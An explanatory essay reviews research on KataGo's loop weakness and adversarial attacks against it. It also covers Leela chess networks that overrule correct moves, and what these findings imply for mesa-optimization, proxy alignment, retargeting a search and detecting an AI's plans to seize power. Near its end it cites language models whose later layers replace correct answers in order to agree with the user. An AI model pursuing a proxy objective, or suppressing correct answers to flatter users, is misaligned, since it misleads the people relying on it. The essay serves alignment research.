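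The same error could affect eyes. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, describes a network that walks along a group in every direction and counts "eyes and/or liberties". Miscounting eyes may explain more of KataGo's failures than miscounting liberties, because the program already receives correct liberty counts. Overcounting eyes is also more damaging, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still be in danger.

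Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right. When a reader objected that KataGo solves other problems in which one group surrounds another, Wu replied that this supports the explanation. KataGo's error disappears if the surrounding stones don't form a closed loop, even when the inner group is still trapped. Leela Zero and two other independently trained programs also badly misjudged positions with loops.

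Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside KataGo by comparing boards that differed by one or two stones, so that the loop was closed on one board and broken on the other. The changes hardly affected the score and did not alter the best moves or which groups were really safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board. These channels did not change when the team altered another stone on a board where the loop was already broken.

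The channels evidently respond to closed loops, but the comparison does not show that they count anything. The team did not copy values between the boards to test whether these channels cause the error. They acknowledge that the fault may begin earlier, since training against the attack substantially changed the network from about layer 21. Wu's theory explains the behaviour well, but these measurements do not identify the messages it proposes.

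### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with loops, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that used search. That fits Wu's view that the network had simply been trained on too few examples.

The improvement did not cover new kinds of loop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a fresh adversary against each. The table shows how often the new adversaries won with loop attacks at two levels of search by the defender:

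| Defence | 4,096 steps per move | 65,536 steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on selected loop positions, up to May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | | 78% |

In the second defence, each version of KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary, and then a new adversary looked for another weakness. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but lost to loops of a different size or with a different group inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants the same way. KataGo seems to have learned many particular cases but not the simple rule that covers them.

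The vision transformer tests Wu's explanation more directly, because it does not need to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The team trained it from scratch through self-play, and it still had the weakness. It even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 search steps per move. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although Wu had said before this experiment that a transformer might or might not have the weakness. The part of his theory about rare examples and an easier, faulty rule could still be right.

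Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play training is the likely remaining cause. Ju and colleagues' results make this less convincing, because their networks learned from human games and still lost to the original adversary. In games starting from positions that already contained a loop, the convolutional network lost 70% and the mixed network lost 24%. Large loops are rare in human games too, so scarcity could explain both sets of failures. The mixed network's better result does not prove a lasting defence, because nobody trained a new adversary against it in that experiment.

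### Bad judgement inside a real search

The loop attack does not show that Go networks have only memorised patterns, because the complete KataGo engine, which certainly searches, also loses to it. If the network evaluates the loop as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would save it. More search lowers the attack's win rate, but a bad evaluation can still misdirect the search for a long time.

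Wu's proposed counting rule is not a stored pattern either, because it would work for groups of many shapes and sizes, including ones that never appeared in training. But it would fail on a particular kind of connection. A network can therefore learn a procedure that is mostly general but still wrong in cases where training rarely penalizes the error. Failure on unusual positions, such as the composed chess problems on which Leela did poorly, does not by itself show whether a network is using a faulty procedure or recalling stored examples.

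Another of Tseng and colleagues' attacks is closer to a failure of look-ahead. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones, apparently so that KataGo can take one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and KataGo loses a large group as a result. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move. The trap is only two or three moves deep, and KataGo's inputs mark moves that the repetition rule makes illegal. Yet its network makes the same predictions in these positions under every version of the rule. The network has apparently learned that the shape is usually harmless, and does not check the short sequence that makes it dangerous here.

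In a ladder, Leela Zero can base a move on a stone that matters only 30 moves later, apparently by checking a diagonal. Depth alone is therefore weak evidence of search when a tactic has a regular shape on the board. Chess combinations are less regular, so they offer fewer such shortcuts.

A better test in Go would use ladders where the shortcut of checking for the nearest stone on a diagonal gives the wrong answer. An experimenter could place stones of both colours near the path, so that the result depends on which stone the ladder reaches first and whether a move along the way puts another group in atari. Moving one stone one point would sometimes reverse the outcome. A network that only uses the shortcut should make systematic mistakes on these boards, while one that follows the moves should get many right.

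## Checking whether the final move follows the look-ahead

If a network has worked out a winning line, we would expect it to play the first move of that line. Sandmann and colleagues tracked how T82 ranks moves from layer to layer and found thousands of puzzles where the right move ranks first partway through the network but drops below another move in later layers. They conclude that the look-ahead works in these puzzles but is overridden by a learned preference for safe play.

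### Reading a preference from every layer

The policy head normally reads only the output of the last layer. To find out which move T82 favours after layer 8, for example, the team did the following:

1. They ran the network normally through layer 8.
2. They set to zero everything that the later attention heads and per-square calculations would have added.
3. They kept the later rescaling steps, because the policy head expects numbers that have passed through them, but dropped the constants those steps add.
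4. They gave the result to the unchanged policy head.

Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer. These decoders learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements the team was looking for. Keeping the constants in step 3 changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

A high probability for a move in a middle layer is more informative than a low one, because a low one may only mean that the policy head decodes that layer poorly. But even a high probability doesn't show why the move scores well.

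Captures usually lead first, then checks, then moves that only make sense a few turns later. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and mating with a rook from h6, much like the g6 puzzle with the colours reversed. Captures lead through layer 5. The knight move then leads for three layers, until a check that loses the queen overtakes it and reaches 49%. A quiet rook move leads after layer 12, but the knight move finishes with 87.6%.

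In the g6 puzzle itself, the main rival is a rook move that attacks the black queen. T82's layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

| After layer | Knight to g6 (correct) | Rook to c4 | Queen check on g8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 14 (final) | 70.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

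T82 often drops a move that it favoured in earlier layers. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers, up to about layer 12, ranked the moves quite differently from the final output. Most of the changes are improvements. The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points, more than half of the gain in playing strength over the last three layers.

### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

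Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks highest after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 such puzzles using filters modelled on those from 2024. They also required T82 to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. T82 can therefore complete these combinations when the first move is played for it.

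In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the line, which the team counts as a sacrifice. The line ends in mate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two, well within the range where Cruz found effects of future moves. The team also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

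In the most striking example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture already has the highest probability after layer 0, at 45.7%, and reaches 88.3% after layer 12. It then falls to 30.6% and ends at 5.8%, while a queen retreat to c8 ends at 37.0%. T82's value head puts Black's chance of winning at 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

Other cases are much closer. In one mate in two, the right move finishes with a probability of 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the right move is 26% after layer 13 and 16% at the end. In more than half of them, the right move stops being the most probable move before the last layer.

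### Repeating the 2024 tests

The team then repeated the patching, blocking and probing experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar:

- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, the effect was larger than 95% of those from patching a random square.
- Cutting the L12H12 link from the third move's target to the first move's lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.
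- A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may simply be harder to read.

T82 evidently represents the winning continuation in many puzzles that it gets wrong. But search and recall would both produce this evidence, so the results cannot show that T82 calculated the solution and then discarded it.

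The forgotten puzzles also don't show that look-ahead caused the right move to lead. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of them, and the early layers already favour captures and checks. The queen capture on f1 led 12 layers before L12H12 could have contributed. A puzzle qualifies if the right move leads after any earlier layer, so some of the 8,648 probably qualified because a simple preference happened to pick it.

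The team addressed this by cutting the L12H12 link and reading the preference after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the right move led at that point and patching had shown signs of look-ahead. Cutting the link removed the right move's lead in 29.9% of them, against 5.8% when they cut the other link in that head with the most weight. Also cutting the matching link in L13H3 raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for comparable cuts.

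These figures are good evidence that look-ahead contributes to many of the late leads. They are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. Still, the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles after both cuts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the "computed" solutions depended on look-ahead at all.

### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they used the formulas for threats and king safety in Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation. For each layer, they averaged the change in a score over all legal moves, weighted by the probability that the layer gives each move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 30 centipawns of threats and 30% to one that removes 10, its preference for threats is:

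0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 18 centipawns

In ordinary game positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent or expose the opposing king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then looked for a direction in T82's internal values that changes this preference. They calculated it from 10,000 game positions, without using any puzzles, and added it to the values for every square. The best setting made T82 give less weight to the opponent's threats from layer 13 onward. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved in full from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Random directions helped much less. The best setting also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the team had not used to choose it.

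This is strong evidence that a preference for caution helps keep T82 from choosing the right moves, but weaker evidence that it calculated those moves. Puzzle solutions are unusually aggressive, so any change that makes T82 play more aggressively should help it solve more puzzles. With the same steering, T82 solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. These rates imply that about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore.

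The team checked whether their directions merely favour certain types of move, such as captures and checks. That preference explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related directions worked better than it alone would predict. A more direct check would use pairs of similar positions where the same sacrifice wins in one and fails in the other. If steering restores calculated solutions, it should raise the probability of the winning sacrifice much more than that of the failing one.

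### Comparing T82 with its training target

T82 learned to imitate a search, so training might in principle have taught it to prefer the safe move in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took the search that produces the training targets and ran it, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, T82 would have been trained to play the right move.

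The output after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. Much of that contrast arises because the team sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. The ratings show that the last layer helps overall, but it seems to apply a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where that preference is wrong.

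The complete engine usually corrects the mistake. The table shows how often it found the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on which layer supplied the move probabilities:

| Search budget (positions) | Probabilities from the last layer | Probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

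The search succeeds because T82 forecasts a much higher chance of winning after the right move than before it, 75.6% on average compared with 21.6%. The engine gets the higher forecast by running the network again on the new board. A search inside a single forward pass would have to produce the same information without the second run, and the first forecast doesn't reflect that information.

### The missed mate on h7

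BT4 shows a similar weakness in the position from Lin and colleagues. It gives the queen's mate on h7 a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gives a pawn capture. Switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 makes BT4 favour the mate. Removing the pawn from the board has a similar effect and raises the mate's probability to 91.7%.

BT4 represents some of what makes the mate work. The queen needs the support of a bishop on d3, and three attention features carry information about that bishop to the h7 square. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability BT4 gave the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%.

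Removing the pawn raises the mate's probability mainly by lowering the scores of competing moves. The pawn capture's raw score falls from 2.26 to −2.29, and that of another queen move falls from 1.95 to −1.42. If only these two scores had changed and the mate's had stayed at 2.04, the mate's probability would still have risen to about 73%. With the pawn on the board, BT4 had given the mate a fairly high score, but it had scored the pawn capture higher.

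Lin and colleagues offer evidence that the pawn makes White's queen on h3 look secure. When they switched off the pawn-detecting feature but left the pawn on the board, a second feature, linked to the queen's protection, became 37% less active. But when they suppressed this second feature directly, the mate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 63 from removing the pawn. The queen's apparent safety therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

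The example fits Sandmann and colleagues' account of excessive caution, but it is harder to explain if BT4 is searching, since even a search one move deep should have found the mate. But such misses are rare, so a single one is weak evidence of how BT4 usually chooses moves.

### A calculation overruled or a pattern outvoted

Sandmann and colleagues' interpretation has become stronger since their first version. In 2025, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they asked whether T82 refines its choice smoothly from layer to layer, and abandoned solutions were one sign that it does not. In the November 2026 version, they focus on these solutions, which they describe as "algorithmically computed" and overridden by safety preferences. The layer-by-layer readings directly support the original claim, but the newer claim also depends on treating the 2024 signs of look-ahead as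 signs of an algorithm.

Someone who thinks the network recalls tactics can accept all of these measurements and explain them differently. On this view, one pattern favors the sacrifice because similar sacrifices have worked, while others favor a retreat because giving up a queen usually loses. The late layers add up these contributions, and in unusual positions the total favors the wrong move. Steering reduces the weight of the patterns on one side. T82 never established that the line wins, so there was no calculated result for the late layers to override.

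The strongest argument for recall is that caution should not matter once a search has found a forced mate. King safety and material are useful because they help predict how the game will continue, and checkmate ends it.

One reply is that an internal search might be unreliable. With only 15 layers, it could overlook a defence, and training might teach the late layers to discount its results. Suppose that sacrifices which look winning inside the network really win 60% of the time. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), a sacrifice is worth 1 if it works and −0.8 if it fails:

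0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = 0.28

A safe move worth 0.4 would then be better, so a network could search and still have good reason to reject a winning line.

This reply does not work for the capture on f1. T82 forecasts a 96% chance that Black will lose, rising to about 99% or higher after every alternative to the capture. Since Black would almost certainly lose otherwise, even a small chance of mate would justify the sacrifice. Either T82 had no usable estimate that the line might win, or its late layers favor safe moves regardless of what those moves are worth. In the second case, T82 might generate and evaluate lines, but it would not choose between them by comparing the results.

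The forgotten puzzles are therefore evidence against a search that controls the final move. They are much weaker evidence against a search that contributes a score alongside other factors, and that kind of search is hard to distinguish from a set of broad patterns that also contribute a score. Sandmann and colleagues' account is compatible with either search or patterns, because their tests show that T82 contains information about the line and that this information has some influence, but not how T82 obtained it.

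To narrow this down, researchers could sort the forgotten puzzles by the value of the best safe alternative to the sacrifice. If the late layers sensibly discount an unreliable search, they should overrule it less often when every safe move loses. If they simply add up patterns, overruling it should depend more on how dangerous the sacrifice looks.

Researchers could also apply the value head after every layer, as the team did with the policy head. If T82 calculates the mate in the f1 puzzle, its forecast of a win should rise sharply around layer 12, before the late layers suppress the capture. The forecast might stay low throughout if a pattern only supports the move. The value head may not give meaningful forecasts from the middle layers, so researchers would first have to check that the forecast rises this way in puzzles T82 solves.

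The most direct experiment would change whether the sacrifice works without changing how familiar it looks. Researchers could remove one kind of defence from the training games, then add a defence of that kind to the puzzle so that the sacrifice fails. They would then check whether the middle layers, where the preference for safe moves has less influence, still ranked the sacrifice first. If they did not, T82 would be evaluating the line. If they did, and only the late layers rejected the sacrifice, the early solution would look like a recalled pattern that happened to be right in the original puzzle.

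## What each reading implies for mesa-optimization arguments

The Leela experiments attracted attention outside chess because of a 2019 argument about what training can produce. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that do well on the training objective. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

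Programmers choose the training objective, but nobody directly chooses the mesa-objective, so the two may differ. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. The network might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things and later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives match the inner alignment problem.

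"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Strong play therefore isn't enough to make the Leela chess network T82 a mesa-optimizer. The network would have to search through a space of options, guided by an internal objective.

### Checking T82 against the definition

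| Part of the definition | If T82 searches | If T82 recalls tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Space of options | A few lines of play | The legal moves |
| Search | It generates lines, evaluates them and compares the results | None; patterns raise or lower the score of each move |
| Objective | Some test of the positions where lines end, which nobody has located | None needed |

T82 scores every legal move whether it searches or recalls tactics, but picking the highest-scoring move does not make it a mesa-optimizer. An image classifier picks its label the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks do not generally perform optimization. If T82 only recalls tactics, then it is not a mesa-optimizer.

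If T82 searches, it has the first two parts, and the difficulty is finding the objective. The policy head does not take the value head's forecast of the game's result as input, so that forecast cannot guide the choice of move in the same forward pass, even though the value head seems the obvious place to look for an objective.

T82's moves also often conflict with its own forecasts. Sandmann and colleagues examined the "forgotten" puzzles, where a middle layer favours the right move but the final output does not, and found that the value head rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of cases. T82 may not have had that information when it chose, but it was not choosing the move its value head would rate highest.

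The objective might instead be a collection of smaller tests inside the body, such as whether the king has an escape and whether a line wins material. Jenner expected any search in Leela to be specific to chess and to use many rules of thumb, and thought it could work without any representation of the aim of winning. On that view, T82 could search without being a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger seems to accept a looser standard for what counts as an objective. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020), he called it natural for an objective to consist of separate pieces for different situations. If T82 searches with one test for mate and another for material, it might meet this standard. The two standards could therefore classify the same network differently, and no measurement of T82 would settle which standard is right.

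The complete Leela engine has all three parts, so it is an optimizer, but programmers wrote its search. The worry about mesa-optimization concerns search that training produces without anyone intending it.

### Whether the objective could differ from the trained one

T82's policy head trained to match a search's visit counts, not to win games, and these aims can conflict. Suppose two moves both win, and the search gives 60% of its visits to one and 40% to the other. The training penalty is the cross-entropy, which adds up each move's share of visits times the negative logarithm of the network's probability for it:

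- Network A gives the moves 60% and 40%: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.67
- Network B gives them 95% and 5%: −0.6 × ln 0.95 − 0.4 × ln 0.05 = 1.23

Both networks play the same winning move, but B has nearly twice the penalty. A network that searched for wins would therefore have an objective different from its training objective. The difference would be harmless in most positions, because the search usually favours moves that win.

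A less harmless possibility is that T82 searches for something that usually goes with winning, such as capturing material. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment. They expect a limit on running time to encourage it, because a network with a ready-made proxy need not work out how each gain contributes to the final goal, and a forward pass through 15 layers is a strict limit. A network that searched for material would play well in ordinary games but choose the wrong move when a queen sacrifice forces mate.

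Leela does make mistakes of this kind. It can forecast a near-certain loss when it has a forced mate but is far behind in material, and T82 rejects many winning sacrifices. But a network that recalls tactics would make the same mistakes if its patterns came from games in which the player with more material usually won, so the mistakes do not reveal a mesa-objective.

The preference for safe moves in T82's late layers is also ambiguous. If T82 searched for king safety, it should find plans that expose its king for a move or two but leave it safer at the end. Sandmann and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of each move, so their results do not distinguish a search for safety from a simple bias towards safe-looking moves. They did show that the training target would have favoured the right move in these puzzles, though the puzzles probably never occurred in training. T82 therefore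 departs from its training objective in unfamiliar positions, but nobody has shown that it pursues another objective.

Jenner accepted that the 2024 results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually coincides with winning. Jenner was reasonably optimistic that researchers could find out in Leela's case, but only with a lot more work.

### What one case of learned search would prove

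If the chess network T82 searches, then training can produce search in a network that nobody designed to search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

They did suggest that if a network learned by trial and error to play chess well without hand-written search, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, and so become a mesa-optimizer. The best chess programs at the time relied on hand-written search. T82 is close to the network they imagined, since it plays strongly in a single pass. If it does so by recall, their suggestion was probably wrong for play at this level.

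But a hand-written search supplied T82's training targets, which could make the network either more or less likely to learn search itself. The network does better in training if it can anticipate what the search will find, which favors learning a compressed search. In the full engine, however, the program does the searching, and the network only has to suggest moves and judge positions. Hubinger and colleagues expected built-in search to reduce the benefit of learning another one. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so T82 is an imperfect test of their suggestion.

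Finding search in T82 would also be little evidence of how often training produces it, and failing to find it would not show that training never does. The recurrent networks that play Sokoban are already a clearer case of learned planning, because they were trained without a search program and researchers have traced how their plans develop, so the possibility of learned planning does not depend on Leela. If T82 does search, it would add an example from a network built to play as well as possible rather than to study planning.

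It might also suggest how far such learning goes. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the chess transformers trained by Ruoss and colleagues improved little beyond about eight layers, and took this as a sign that ordinary networks have trouble learning deeper look-ahead.

### Pointing a search at a new goal

A general search would interest safety researchers for another reason: they might be able to change its goal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that the AI has learned a general search procedure that accepts different goals. It also assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Researchers would then:

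1. find the internal concept;
2. find the search procedure;
3. set the concept as the procedure's goal.

If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, because the researchers would choose the internal objective directly, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

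If a network plays chess by recalling tactics, it has no goal that researchers could replace. To make it pursue something else, they would have to change the tactics one by one or retrain the network.

Even a network that searches may be hard to retarget. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system with limited computation can consider only a small number of plans, so much of its skill lies in choosing them. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for recognising promising moves would no longer help, because they all concern winning.

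The same problem would affect a small search inside T82. Suppose it considers four of about 30 legal moves at each of its turns, and its choice of those four is unrelated to the new goal. The best move for the new goal would be among them with probability 4/30, or about 13%. The search would still run, but it would have only about a 1.8% chance of considering a plan that needs two such moves, and about a 0.2% chance of considering one that needs three.

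Wentworth replied that some rules of thumb depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, the straight-line distance to a maze's exit, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide for any start and finish. A general search could produce such guides itself by ignoring some constraints and solving the easier problem first. T82's heads for piece movement are similarly reusable, since a knight moves the same way whatever the player wants, but T82's preference for certain sacrifices isn't reusable.

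The disagreement narrowed when Wentworth described a search procedure that repeatedly calls itself with new subproblems, so it has to accept different goals. Shah found this design plausible but still expected trained systems to be more closely fitted to their tasks.

T82 gives little support to the idea of a replaceable goal. Its input describes the board but not the player's goal, and that goal never changed during training. If T82 reuses one step for several future moves, as Cruz suspects, the step may always serve the same kind of goal. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains a retargetable search, although the team did not look for one. The proposed retraining of Leela on helpmates, where the two sides cooperate, would test how quickly it adapts to a new goal, but not whether someone could directly replace the old one.

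Researchers can still redirect a network without finding a goal inside it. Sandmann and colleagues got T82 to solve more puzzles by making it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This method works on either reading, but it changes only how T82 balances the factors it already uses. It would not make T82 competent at a game with a different aim.

### Whether capable networks need to search

People who favour the recall reading conclude, more reassuringly, that if a network can play chess at this level by recall, other capable networks need not be mesa-optimizers. There is also an independent argument for this conclusion. Shah considers search inefficient compared with good rules of thumb and expects training to strongly favour efficiency.

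*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes a similar argument against one of the main reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a search can be very compact. For example, a general program for solving mazes may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. The 2022 paper replies that running a search uses some of the network's fixed computation and memory, which could have gone towards a better direct response, and that training does not favour compactness strongly enough to make up for this.

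If T82 relies on recall, it is a good example of a network that plays well without learning to search, but chess has fixed rules and T82 trained on a vast number of positions. Adding a search program still makes the engine much stronger, so even in chess, recall has not removed the benefit of search.

The reassuring conclusion is weakest for systems that must handle new situations. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, once reasoned that useful AI could avoid the danger because language models were useful without pursuing goals. Gillen now considers this wrong for superhuman systems, because a system that overcomes unfamiliar obstacles needs some model of why its actions lead to certain outcomes and has to choose actions because they lead to those outcomes.

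A recalled chess tactic does not meet Gillen's requirement, because the network has not worked out where the move leads. If a network played at expert level by recall, that would show that impressive ability in a familiar domain does not require a mesa-optimizer. Ability in unfamiliar domains might still require one.

### Harm without an internal search

A network without a mesa-objective can still do the wrong thing competently. Barnett's example is an agent that follows a list of rules, each of which says what to do in one situation. The agent lands a spacecraft on the moon, and every landing pad in training is red. It has learned these rules:

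| What the agent detects | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

Later, when the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent steers smoothly into the crater. It never generates possible flights or scores them against an objective, so it is not a mesa-optimizer, but it fails in the same way as the network that headed for red objects instead of doors.

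Hubinger replied that an agent would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, but was quite uncertain about this. Another commenter said that if bundles of rules could compete with search in complex surroundings, it is unclear why humans evolved the ability to search through possible actions.

Barnett answered that the rules could call powerful subroutines, including ones that search. For example, one rule might start a program that finds the fastest route to Paris. That program could work perfectly, and the system could still fail because the rule started it in the wrong situation. Someone who inspected only the searches and their objectives would miss the problem.

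T82 may have a similar structure. If a preference for safe moves overrides its look-ahead, as Sandmann and colleagues argue, correcting the look-ahead's objective would not help. The comparison with Barnett's agent is only partial, however, because T82 loses a game when it refuses a sacrifice, whereas the lander flies skilfully to the wrong destination.

If T82 relies on recall, that is also some evidence about Hubinger's reply, though it is mixed. It would show that a network can become very capable without search. But Hubinger was concerned with robust capabilities, and chess networks do much worse on some kinds of unfamiliar positions.

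Abram Demski questions whether the definition by Hubinger and colleagues should require search. *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process examines many options and picks one. A controller acts directly on its surroundings and keeps responding to what happens, like a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room gets cold. A controller need not represent its goal, so an observer may have to infer one. Demski points out that the definition covers only selection.

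Whether T82 searches within one pass is a separate question from whether its play steers towards an outcome. Over a whole game, even a T82 that relied on recall would behave somewhat like a controller. It would respond to each new position with a move, and the game would tend towards checkmate against most opponents, without the network representing checkmate as a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They are ultimately concerned about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that we lack a clear idea of what counts as search, because the possible algorithms are much more varied than the familiar examples. Evidence that T82 lacks a tree search would therefore rule out one way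 it could come to pursue a misaligned goal, but not the others.

### Jenner's own assessment

Jenner described the results as scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". About 10% of Jenner's motivation for the project was to find out whether learned search occurs naturally, and another 10% was to get a simple real example to study. About 35% was to practice understanding complex algorithms inside networks without tracing every detail. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and interesting.

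The two aims about search seemed less valuable to Jenner because the usual safety arguments concern a search with a compact, explicit goal, which Jenner never expected to find in Leela. On the broader aim, the team found evidence of look-ahead but didn't learn much about how it works, and Jenner doubted that such a vague understanding would be directly useful for safety. In the interview with Filan, Jenner still saw value in general methods for detecting and locating planning in a model, but guessed that this project's effect on the largest risks was "probably not that amazing".

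One reader of the LessWrong post was more hopeful. If similar methods worked on future systems that plan in the real world, we might be able to read the future actions that explain an AI's present ones, and so find out whether it was planning to seize power. This would not require finding an explicit goal. Jenner agreed that explicit goals might matter less than the post had suggested, but gave several reasons why the method might not carry over:

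- Chess probably rewards look-ahead more than many other tasks do.
- The team studied unusually tactical puzzles, while much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.
- The states and actions in chess are simple and exactly defined, so researchers know what to look for inside the network.
- Stronger engines can identify the right line, whereas for a real-world system researchers might not have a single case where they know why it acted.

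The last reason may matter most for detecting dangerous plans. Researchers trained the probes for T82's future moves on thousands of puzzles with known solutions. To train a similar probe for plans to seize power, they would need examples in which they already knew the system had such a plan.

### From chess networks to language models

Jenner and colleagues chose to study a chess network because it is more realistic than the small networks researchers often train for study, but easier to interpret than a large language model. Jenner told Filan that planning in a language model might look quite different.

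The biggest difference from T82 is that a language model can reason in writing. T82 has 15 layers in which to choose a move. A language model with 60 layers that writes 500 tokens before answering runs 30,000 layers in sequence, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. It can write down several plans, work out where each leads and compare them, so the depth limit on any search inside T82 applies only to the language model's computation for each token. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save intermediate results to make mesa-optimization more likely, because it gives a system more time to complete its calculations.

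If T82 recalls tactics rather than searching, that would be poor evidence that language models do not search, because they could search in the text they write even if no single forward pass did so. If T82 does search, that would be somewhat better evidence about what a single pass can compute, but language models train mostly on text, where looking ahead may help less often than in chess.

T82 learned from the results of a search, which once made it seem quite unlike a language model. Sandmann and colleagues argue that language models trained to reason now learn in a comparable way. The model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and further training on the successful chains teaches it to produce them more directly. If the comparison holds, the uncertainty about T82 also applies to these models. They might learn to search internally, or only to recall the kinds of reasoning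 that usually succeed.

Sandmann and colleagues also relate the chess results to the debate about hidden abilities. They cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it after the model had seen false examples or because it tended to agree with the user. This resembles the forgotten puzzles. Testing such a model's outputs could therefore underestimate what it can do, and the hidden ability might reappear in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate attack. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether the same happens to solutions that a model works out step by step, as in mathematics.
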